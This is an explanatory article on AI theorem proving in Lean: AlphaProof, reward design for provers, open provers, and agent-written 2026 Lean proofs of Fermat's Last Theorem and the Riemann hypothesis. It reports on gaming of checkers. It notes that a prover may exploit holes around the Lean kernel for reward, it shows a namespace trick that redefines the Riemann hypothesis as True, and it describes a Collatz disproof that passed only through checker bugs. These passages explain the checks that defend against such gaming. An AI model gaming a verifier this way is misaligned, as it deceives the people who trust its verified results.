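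Proofs differ from board games in two ways that required changes to the search. There is no fixed list of legal tactics, so the search can generate new ones at a state it has already expanded. A tactic can also split a goal into several, all of which the prover has to close. Suppose induction leaves a base case that needs one tactic and an inductive step that needs four. *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a post by co-author Julian Schrittwieser, explains that AlphaProof values the pair by its harder half. Each tactic subtracts one point, so the pair is worth −4 and the original goal, which also needs the induction tactic, is worth −5. The search can then work on the two halves separately and put most of its effort into the inductive step.

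### Extra training on a single problem

For problems that even a long search doesn't solve, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, use a method they call *test-time reinforcement learning*. The system generates millions of variants of the target problem. A variant might restrict the claim to even numbers, or to numbers below some bound. The system attempts these variants and trains on the proofs it finds, repeating this until it can solve the target.

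The network that proves the theorem therefore has different weights from the one that started on it, and is specialized for that one problem. The researchers say this specialization takes multiple days of computation. Ordinary search, by contrast, keeps only the proof when it ends and discards all other information it gained about the problem.

### The 2024 olympiad, problem by problem

Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry. The contest has six problems worth seven points each.

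| Problem | Field | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Find all real α for which ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n | AlphaProof solved it |
| 2 | Number theory | Find all pairs of positive integers a, b for which gcd(aⁿ + b, bⁿ + a) is the same for all large n | AlphaProof solved it |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Show that part of a sequence that counts its own earlier terms eventually repeats | Unsolved |
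| 4 | Geometry | Show that two angles in a figure add up to 180° | AlphaGeometry 2 solved it in 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Find how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid with hidden monsters | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | For functions f that satisfy a given condition, find the largest possible number of different values of f(r) + f(−r) | AlphaProof solved it |

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave the four solutions full marks. The total of 28 was one point below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 human contestants reached. Only five contestants solved problem 6.

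The comparison with the contestants has limits. Students get two sessions of four and a half hours, while the slowest of the machine solutions took up to three days. People also translated the problems into formal language by hand before the systems started. For problem 2 the result looks roughly like this:

```lean
theorem imo_2024_p2 :
    {(a, b) : ℕ × ℕ | 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧
      ∃ g N, 0 < g ∧ ∀ n ≥ N, Nat.gcd (a ^ n + b) (b ^ n + a) = g}
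    = {(1, 1)} := by
  sorry
```

The olympiad asks students to find the pairs, but a Lean theorem has to state them, so the last line contains the answer, {(1, 1)}. Candidate answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro rather than from people, according to a passage of the paper that a reader copied into Wieser's thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025). The model, which could also run Python, generated hundreds of candidates for problems 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the right answer was among them each time. The system therefore had the correct number for problem 5 but could not prove it.

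### The olympiad since 2024

Since then, progress at the contest has come largely from models that write ordinary prose. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini without Lean. But Tan notes that Harmonic's Aristotle, which proves theorems in Lean like AlphaProof, also reached gold level that year.

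In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that only seven of 666 human contestants did the same. The companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to submit within a time limit, and sent their solutions to the organisers for grading. The investor Deedy Das also reported perfect scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Those scores deserve less weight because, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), AI agents based on Claude, rather than the organisers, graded the solutions.

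After the 2024 contest, the commentary *AlphaProof and the IMO* raised the possibility that such systems might remain unable to find solutions people would call creative. The 2026 results largely remove that doubt at olympiad level, and they also show that a system can solve every problem without formal proof. The remaining advantage of a Lean proof is in grading. Das had to trust one set of language models to grade another, whereas a reader of a Lean proof has to check only that the formal statement matches the problem. Axiom Math used this advantage in December 2025 at the Putnam competition, a hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. The company's own *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that its prover solved all 12 problems in Lean, eight of them within the exam time.

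### What the checker's verdict can teach

Reinforcement learning depends on how attempts are scored, and for most tasks good scores are slow to obtain or unreliable. People take a long time to grade essays, and a network trained to imitate their grades may give a high score to an essay that merely sounds good. Lean checks proofs without a human grader, always gives the same verdict on the same proof, and is unaffected by fluent writing. It can also check proofs that are too hard for its users to write.

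The same strictness has drawbacks. A model that trains for long enough may find a hole in the software around the kernel and earn reward by exploiting it. The reward also doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the proof. One published AlphaProof proof, of a Putnam problem from 2018, is a dense block of symbols with almost no named steps. It failed when the mathematician Timothy Chow pasted it into a newer version of Lean, probably because the tactic `field_simp` had changed. A person would struggle to repair the proof by reading it.

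The most serious drawback is that every failed proof scores zero, whether it goes wrong only in the last line or is nonsense throughout. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. In the other 90 per cent of cases, the model learns nothing about the theorem.

A common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) makes the problem explicit. The model writes a group of attempts at the same theorem, and attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets the *advantage*

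Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. If all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and nothing changes, so the model learns almost entirely from theorems that it can already sometimes prove. With groups of 16, a theorem that the model proves one time in a hundred produces a group with both successes and failures about 15 per cent of the time. For a theorem it proves one time in 10,000, this happens 0.16 per cent of the time.

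### Ways to get a signal from hard theorems

One remedy is to choose carefully which theorems the prover attempts. AlphaProof and NanoProof both use what Kripner and Straka call a *matchmaker*. After a set number of attempts at a theorem, the matchmaker lowers that theorem's priority if the prover has proved it several times in a row or has never proved it. NanoProof also lowers the priority of any theorem with a one-tactic proof, since no shorter proof can exist. The result is a *curriculum* that adjusts to the model's ability. Test-time training on variants builds such a curriculum for a single target theorem by creating easier theorems to train on.

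It also helps to split the theorem up. A proof with four independent parts, each of which succeeds one time in ten, succeeds as a whole one time in 10,000. Attempted separately, each part takes ten tries on average, and all four take about 40. Lean makes the split easy to write down, because `sorry` can stand for the missing parts:

```lean
theorem six_dvd (n : Nat) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
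  have h2 : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := sorry
  omega
```

`omega` is a tactic for whole-number arithmetic. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from `h2` and `h3` before anyone has proved either, so a plan whose subgoals don't imply the theorem fails early. A plan can still contain a subgoal that is false or no easier than the theorem. Tan notes that this kind of decomposition is the core idea of DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

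Lean's error messages contain more information than a pass-or-fail result. A model that uses the message to revise its proof is more likely to succeed than one that starts over, and training can reward the corrected attempt. Tan trained a model this way to write verified Dafny programs, and the share that passed rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

### Credit for single tactics

Lean also reports where a proof went wrong. In a proof of five tactics whose third causes an error, the first two were legitimate steps. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turn this into a score for every tactic:

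- 1 if the whole proof passes
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error
- −0.1 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

Tactics after the first error all get the lower score, even if Lean reports no error in them, because the model wrote them on the basis of a broken proof. Kim and Yun then subtract the group's success rate from each score, so a failed attempt loses more on an easy theorem, where most attempts succeed. They add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the first fragment of text in each tactic. That fragment usually contains the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, which determines the strategy.

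If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the success rate is 0.125, and the ordinary advantage is about 2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. In the failed proof of five tactics, the first two tactics start with a total of about −0.55 and the last three with −0.60. This slight difference matters more when all eight attempts fail, because the ordinary advantage is then zero and the tactic scores are the only signal.

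Both scores for failed proofs are negative, so a valid tactic in a failed proof still gets a penalty, but a smaller one. That seems wise, because a model could otherwise collect points by writing harmless steps forever. The scoring also reflects a limit of Lean, which checks whether a step is legal but not whether it helps. For example, with the goal `2 + 2 = 5 ∨ 2 + 2 = 4`, the tactic `left` is valid, but it leaves the prover with `2 + 2 = 5`, which is false.

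Kim and Yun trained two provers with seven billion weights each on 10,000 examples. They tested them on MiniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. These are the percentages of theorems proved within 64 attempts:

| Prover and test | Before | Whole-proof reward | Tactic scores | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 19.0 |
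| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

The largest gain, 2.5 points, is about six of the 244 theorems in MiniF2F's test half. In the other comparisons, the combined method beats whole-proof reward by less than a point or ties with it. The method adds almost no work, since Lean has to check the proofs anyway, so even a small gain is worth having. But the results don't show that it helps the models prove theorems they could never prove before, where the lack of signal is most serious. Both provers were well behind the best of their time. Kim and Yun also found that the best penalties varied somewhat between models and datasets.

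Some design details mattered about as much as the idea itself. Without the rule about the first error, STP-Lean scored 58.2 per cent on MiniF2F. When Kim and Yun spread the tactic scores over every fragment of a tactic, it scored 57.8 per cent. A checking time limit of 5 seconds was too short for many correct proofs and gave the worst results, but 15 seconds did better overall than 30. Kim and Yun suspect that a tighter limit pushes the model towards short, standard proofs, which carry over better to new theorems.

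### The open provers

AlphaProof's code, weights and data remain private. Several groups have released provers that others can run, and most of them start from a large pretrained language model:

| Prover | How it writes proofs | MiniF2F | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | Tree search, one tactic at a time | 50.8% | 16 |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion weights | Best-first search, one tactic at a time | 86.1% | – |
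| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs | 88.1% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs, trained on subgoals | 88.9% | 8,192 |

To produce training proofs for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a large general model sketches the argument as a chain of `have` statements and a smaller prover fills the gaps. The joined proof then becomes a training example. Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained on generated problems of increasing difficulty and taught to revise its proofs using Lean's error messages. The attempts in the table don't all represent the same amount of work, since one attempt in a tree search can involve many calls to Lean.

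NanoProof scored low, but Kripner and Straka used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power and trained their network from scratch. They trained it first on general mathematical text, then on 92,927 proof trees from Mathlib. After that, the prover practised on machine-translated statements and learned from its own successes. It beat the two closest earlier systems, using about a ninetieth of HyperTree Proof Search's computing power and a seventh of ABEL's.

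Each time AlphaProof finds a proof, a program removes unnecessary tactics from it. In one run, this shortened 59 per cent of the proofs longer than one tactic. Forcing the network to vary the first fragment of its proposals raised the score on the validation half of MiniF2F by two points.

Kripner and Straka say it is still unknown whether a small network with a good search can match a large language model given the same computing power. Published comparisons can't settle this, because the computing budgets reported for the other provers leave out the pretraining of the models they started from. A combination may work best. BFS-Prover-V2's score rose to 95.1 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Pro was used to plan its proofs.

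### Unfinished proofs in real projects

Competition problems are short, self-contained and written to have neat solutions. Researchers who formalize mathematics use definitions that exist only in their own project, and they leave a `sorry` wherever a proof is missing. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra et al., 2026) collected 5,663 of these gaps from 78 public Lean projects and tested provers on 1,000 recent ones. More than half came from projects that formalize a particular theorem or theory. To pass, a prover must fill one gap so that the project compiles with no `sorry` or equivalent left there. Most of the gaps had no published solution that a model could have memorized.

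| Approach | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 3 | 11.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 10.8% | 20.5% |
| Fixed list of tactics | 8.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT 5.2 | 6.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| Kimina Prover, 8 billion weights | 1.8% | 7.7% |

Kimina Prover, trained by reinforcement learning against Lean, does well on competition problems. But with 32 attempts at each gap in a proof, it solved fewer gaps than a fixed list of standard tactics did in one pass. General models without that specialised training did up to nearly three times as well as Kimina Prover.

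This is partly because Kimina learned to prove whole theorems, and Letson and colleagues acknowledge that filling a gap inside a proof is slightly unfamiliar to such a model. Kimina is also much smaller than the leading general models. A statement in an unfinished project can be wrong, so some gaps may have no solution, and nobody knows what a perfect prover would score. The general models all date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

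Even so, the ranking is evidence against the idea that a high MiniF2F score measures general skill at proving theorems. Feedback made the largest difference. The best system in the comparison was an agent built on Gemini Flash, which could try up to 16 times and read Lean's errors between attempts. However, the fixed list of tactics closed some gaps that the agent missed.

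## Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but nobody had put all of it into a form that a computer could check. Claude did so in about 13 million lines of Lean. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He had written the proof with Claude, and it was about 17 million lines long. Because there was no earlier proof and no readable account of the new one, confidence in it rests mostly on the software that checks it.

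### Formalizing a known proof

Wiles first announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort to formalize the theorem since 2024, with a five-year, £1 million grant. The first phase of his project aims only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

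Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics for its proof and only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. In ordinary Lean notation it looks roughly like this:

```lean
theorem fermat_last_theorem (a b c n : ℕ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, occasionally suggested what to do next, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon. Claude relied on a lot of human work, though. It built on Mathlib, followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier partial formalization.

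The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for a prime p of at least 5. Then y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) defines an elliptic curve with very unusual properties, called the Frey curve.
2. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that the symmetries of the curve's points of order p do not break up into simpler pieces.
3. Wiles's method shows that the curve is *modular*, meaning that it corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
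4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet replaces this form with a related one of level 2, where the level measures the form's complexity.
5. No suitable form of level 2 exists, so there was no such a, b and c.

Mathlib lacked most of the machinery for steps 2 to 4, so Claude built it. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, whose proof files contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas.

### How the agents divided the work

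Claude's first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents, copies of Claude running in parallel, made early progress but then lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from the Columbia University group DAPLab. Peng and Shuze Chen built it with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha (DAPLab, 2026).

Prove2Me stores each theorem as a *card* with a formal statement, a description in ordinary language and a proof, once an agent has found one. The cards form a graph that records which theorems each proof uses, so agents can see what is still open and search for results already proved. The platform compiles a card's proof against only the statements of the cards it uses, with `sorry` in place of their proofs. This is the same technique as leaving `h2` and `h3` unproved in the divisibility example, applied to some 30,000 statements.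 Dozens of agents can work at once, and nobody has to recompile everything when one proof changes.

The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. Without such a review, an agent can waste days trying to prove a false lemma, delaying every result that depends on it. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case held. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before any agent had started on a proof.

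That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, Claude found that it had made a similar mistake. It had approved a lemma that in effect cancels a multiplication, so that if r times f equals r times g, then f = g. This holds for ordinary numbers when r isn't 0, but not for points on an elliptic curve. Cancellation also fails on a clock, where 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock both double to 2 o'clock. Another agent had objected, so Claude rechecked its own argument, agreed, and decided to post a correction.

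The agents were worse at estimating how long work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that night. On day 10, a step estimated at weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. Claude noticed an underestimate on day 4. A lemma marked as a few days' work depended on Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months.

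At 10 pm on the eleventh day, the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. Several agents checked the status before reporting it. When a team member asked whether the theorem was now formalized, Claude answered that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Such episodes give a favourable picture of the agents, but Claude chose most of the published excerpts, and Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematical claims in them. The proof doesn't depend on the excerpts, but they are weak evidence of how often the agents made mistakes or how reliably they caught them.

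The successful run had a new program for directing the agents as well as the coordination platform, and it could draw on the failed runs, which contributed about 7 per cent of the final proof's lines, not counting generated boilerplate. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* therefore goes further than the evidence when it concludes that the platform was the only difference between failure and success. Still, a shared record of what is proved and what is missing seems a plausible way to keep agents from losing track of a project.

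### Rechecking the whole tree

Claude's caution was justified. Suppose the proof of card A uses card B, and the proof of B uses A. Each compiles if the other's statement is assumed, so both could pass when checked one at a time, although neither is proved. Someone has to confirm that the graph has no such loops and that every branch ends in a finished proof.

The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform, and a day later it built the whole tree as a single Lean project. That build fails if the final theorem uses a `sorry` or any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. It also derives Mathlib's existing statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Using that statement matters because Claude defined many mathematical objects in restricted forms that suited the argument. If one of those definitions is odd, the intermediate theorems that mention it may not mean what their names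 suggest. The final theorem is unaffected because it mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers.

Anthropic then ran a comparison tool from the Lean Focused Research Organization. The tool confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. A separately written checker, nanoda, also accepted the proof.

Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool. Because Lean has had soundness bugs, he also looked for signs of cheating. He had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned, which defined a convenience tactic. He judged cheating extremely unlikely, partly because the code clearly develops the mathematics the theorem needs.

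In *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and noted that Fermat's Last Theorem was the last open item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalize. But he did not think the formal proof taught mathematicians anything about the theorem. He had already put the chance that Wiles's proof was right at 99.9 per cent, and the formal version follows the early literature. He was impressed that software could turn thousands of pages of that literature into checked proofs in eleven days, which suggests to him that formalizing new research as it appears will soon be possible.

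### A proof of an open problem

The *Riemann zeta function* starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This makes sense for complex numbers s with real part above 1, and a standard construction extends it to every s except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis states that every other zero has real part 1/2.

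The Riemann hypothesis is important because it concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Let ψ(x) be the sum of log p over all prime powers pᵏ ≤ x. For example, ψ(10) has one term for each of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and is about 7.83. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that ψ(x) differs from x by at most a constant times √x (log x)². Roughly speaking, this would mean that the primes are spread out as evenly as they could be.

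Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code on 20 November 2026. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start of serious work to 6 October and the breakthrough to 15 November. According to his note, he steered the research towards a promising combination of ideas, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that this was a collaboration with a research mathematician, not a result that anybody could get by sending Claude the question.

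The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, in an announcement endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative. Menow.fr lists four checks they made, which apply to any large Lean proof: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean to be accepted.

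### Is the statement right?

Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, which is, with slight changes of notation:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The condition in brackets excludes the trivial zeros. The condition s ≠ 1 is only a precaution. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one even at s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined. That value isn't zero, so the definition would mean the same without s ≠ 1.

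A reader also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta`, and there is good evidence for it from before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe formalizing the theory of the zeta function and related functions, and using it to prove Dirichlet's theorem that suitable arithmetic progressions contain infinitely many primes. An error in the definitions would probably have interfered with that proof. The American Institute of Mathematics had also already listed Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis` as an open problem, with `sorry` in place of a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped the statement to fit their argument.

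The code also proves a generalized version, for functions such as

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

This is an example of a *Dirichlet L-function*, in which the terms of the zeta function are multiplied by a repeating pattern of numbers called a *Dirichlet character*. The pattern here is 1, 0, −1, 0, which repeats every four terms, so its *modulus* is 4. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the proof covers every modulus and every Dirichlet character, but not wider classes of functions, which the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" sometimes includes. Alpöge expects his method to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis too, which usually means the version for number fields, but he has not claimed a proof.

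### Does the code compile?

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have a formal proof, explains that code should come as a complete project that specifies the exact versions of Lean and its libraries. Without this, others may not be able to compile it.

Alpöge's archive passed this test many times. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), dozens of people had rebuilt it by the time of the joint statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his checks. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors. A second build, on a machine with no network connection, produced the same exported proof, byte for byte. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives the size of that file as more than 61.5 billion bytes.

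### Does it prove that statement?

Code can compile and still prove something else under a famous name. For example, Lean accepts this:

```lean
namespace Shortcut
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem solved : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
end Shortcut
```

Inside the namespace, the new definition takes precedence over Mathlib's, and `True` has a one-word proof. A reader would notice this substitution in four lines, but nobody can read 17 million lines to check for one.

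Two independent comparison tools confirmed that the archive's five main theorems match their intended statements, and that the central one is Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`. According to Sutherland's log, all five also depend only on the three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden `sorry` or an extra assumption. A person therefore has to judge only the main statements and the definitions they use, not the lemmas in between.

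### Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

A bug in Lean's kernel could let a false theorem through even if the proof passed every other check. The people checking the proof therefore exported a copy, which contains no code that could interfere with the checking, and ran it through several separately written programs. HeadTopics reports that nanoda accepted it in under 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three minutes. A third program, lean4lean, accepted all the modules, although five first hit a limit on computing steps and had to be rerun with a higher limit. According to Mint (2026), con-leche and a related program, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

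Sutherland's log was unfinished on 22 November. Lean's official kernel had accepted every module separately, but its replay of the complete export and an end-to-end check were still running. These last runs seem very unlikely to reveal a problem, since other checkers had already accepted the same export.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. This is nearly right but omits the risk of a misstated hypothesis, which no checker can detect. That risk is small here because mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis says and had written it in Lean well before the proof.

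### Navier–Stokes and the choice of statement

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether these equations always have well-behaved solutions is, like the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one.

Accounts of OpenAI's result differ on how much it settles. ENTER.CO says it solves part of the prize problem. Understanding AI calls it a solution, but reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof. That comparison implies that the problem involves more than one thing to prove.

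The equations for a fluid's velocity u and pressure p are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0,

where ν is the fluid's viscosity and f is an outside force. The Clay Institute's official description accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that a smooth flow always stays smooth, one for fluid filling infinite space and one for a pattern that repeats in every direction. Both of these set f to zero. The other two say that smoothness can fail, and they let the author choose the force.

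A proof that a fluid can break down under a carefully chosen force would therefore satisfy the official wording, but it wouldn't settle whether a fluid can break down without one. Lean could check a proof of either case, and the formal statement would show which case had been proved. Mathematicians would still have to decide whether that was the question they cared about, much as programmers have to decide whether a specification describes the software they want.

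### Cost and reuse

In the Fermat run, an internal model that Anthropic compares to Claude Fable 5.1 produced about six billion tokens. The Next Web estimates that this would cost $300,000 at Fable's list price, or about $10 for each of the 29,511 theorems. Anthropic's actual cost was probably different, because it doesn't pay list price for its own model and the estimate leaves out staff time. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work reportedly cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems in parallel. Smaller projects are much cheaper. Anthropic says that agents running on three personal subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, in three days.

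A finished proof of this kind is easy to reuse as a fact. Mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then Q". Under propositions as types, such a result is a function from proofs of the hypothesis to proofs of Q. If someone has written it in Lean as `conditional`, and Alpöge's proof is called `rh`, then `conditional rh` is a proof of Q that people can use without understanding how either part works.

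The code is much harder to reuse as a library. Claude acknowledges this in its comparison of the Fermat proof with Buzzard's project, which Anthropic published. Claude proved its versions of the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and Wiles only in the special cases the argument needed, whereas a theorem in Mathlib should appear once, in general form. The agents also duplicated one another's work because they worked on each card separately. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of statements in other files, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 places.

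Keeping the code working also takes a lot of computing time and repair work. A clean build takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. When Anthropic moved the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26 per cent of the main proof files changed, and 19 per cent needed individual repairs. Computational Complexity (2026), discussing a recent history of Lean, notes that early users constantly had to repair their libraries for the same reason. A pinned copy of the old version will still confirm the theorem, but anyone who wants to use it with current Mathlib needs a maintained copy.

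For now, little of the Fermat code can enter Mathlib. According to The Next Web, the library has around 3,000 proposed changes waiting and does not accept reviews by AI, and its reviewers are reluctant to spend time on machine-written code. Mathlib also expects contributors to understand anything an AI writes for them. Claude suggests that people could rewrite the more general parts, such as the theory of modular curves, using its files as a reference. Buzzard is more positive and says such proofs are now robust enough to build on. The Fermat proof partly supports him, since its later layers rest on thousands of earlier machine-written theorems.

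Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge has described his own code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He thinks much of it will turn out to be unnecessary. Mint and others reported that his work with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he has since said the number was a joke.

### Checked before anyone understood it

Mathematicians checked Wiles's proof in 1993 by trying to understand it, which is how they found the gap. The Lean community could certify the Riemann proof in a day because the check did not require understanding. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that people could not have checked it themselves, since even the code is far too long for anyone to digest.

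Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length from Alpöge's note, which describes some of the strategy. Mathematicians long ago proved a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials over a finite number system replace whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's method for proving some cases of this version bounds the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a function that is zero at all of them. If the function has degree D and N such zeros, each repeated at least m times, then N is at most D/m. For a given D, the bound therefore gets tighter as m increases.

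Mathematicians usually show that a zero is repeated by differentiating the function, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says the new argument instead uses *theta lifts*, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. To study the primes up to X, it applies a chain of about √X theta lifts, each of which partly substitutes for a repeated zero. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which is the detail Alpöge expects to surprise other mathematicians most.

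This explains the analogy, but not in nearly enough detail for a specialist to follow the proof step by step. Alpöge admits he has not mastered all the mathematics in it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, considers the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and says no human understands it yet. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks without finding an error, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and has circulated a draft explaining some of the methods. In late November there was still no conventional write-up of the whole argument.

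Anthropic combined human and formal checking for an earlier Claude result about the zeta function, which did not settle the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and another staff mathematician, Ralph Furman, studied the argument while Claude and a colleague formalized it in Lean. This is harder to do with 17 million lines, but it seems a better model for results of ordinary length.

Mathematicians want to learn more from a proof than its conclusion. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports a comment that Hector Pasten, a mathematician at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, made to Scientific American. He said that mathematicians have only part of a dictionary between branches of their subject, and that the proof would fill in the rest if it is correct and people come to understand it. A certificate alone can't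 complete that dictionary. It confirms results that had assumed the hypothesis, but anyone who wants to adapt the method to another problem has to know which of the 175,187 modules contain the new ideas.

Alessandro Maria Masullo's rival manuscript, about 900 pages written without AI, aims to prove the Riemann hypothesis by another route. People can read it, but he says it is unfinished and has problems, and nobody has yet established whether it is correct.

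The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. So even if a paper appeared immediately, Alpöge could not receive the prize before late 2028.

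## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and the reliability of checkers

The *Collatz conjecture* states that repeatedly applying a certain rule to any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and to multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found a counterexample. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, the separately written checker. The disproof depended on a bug in each program.

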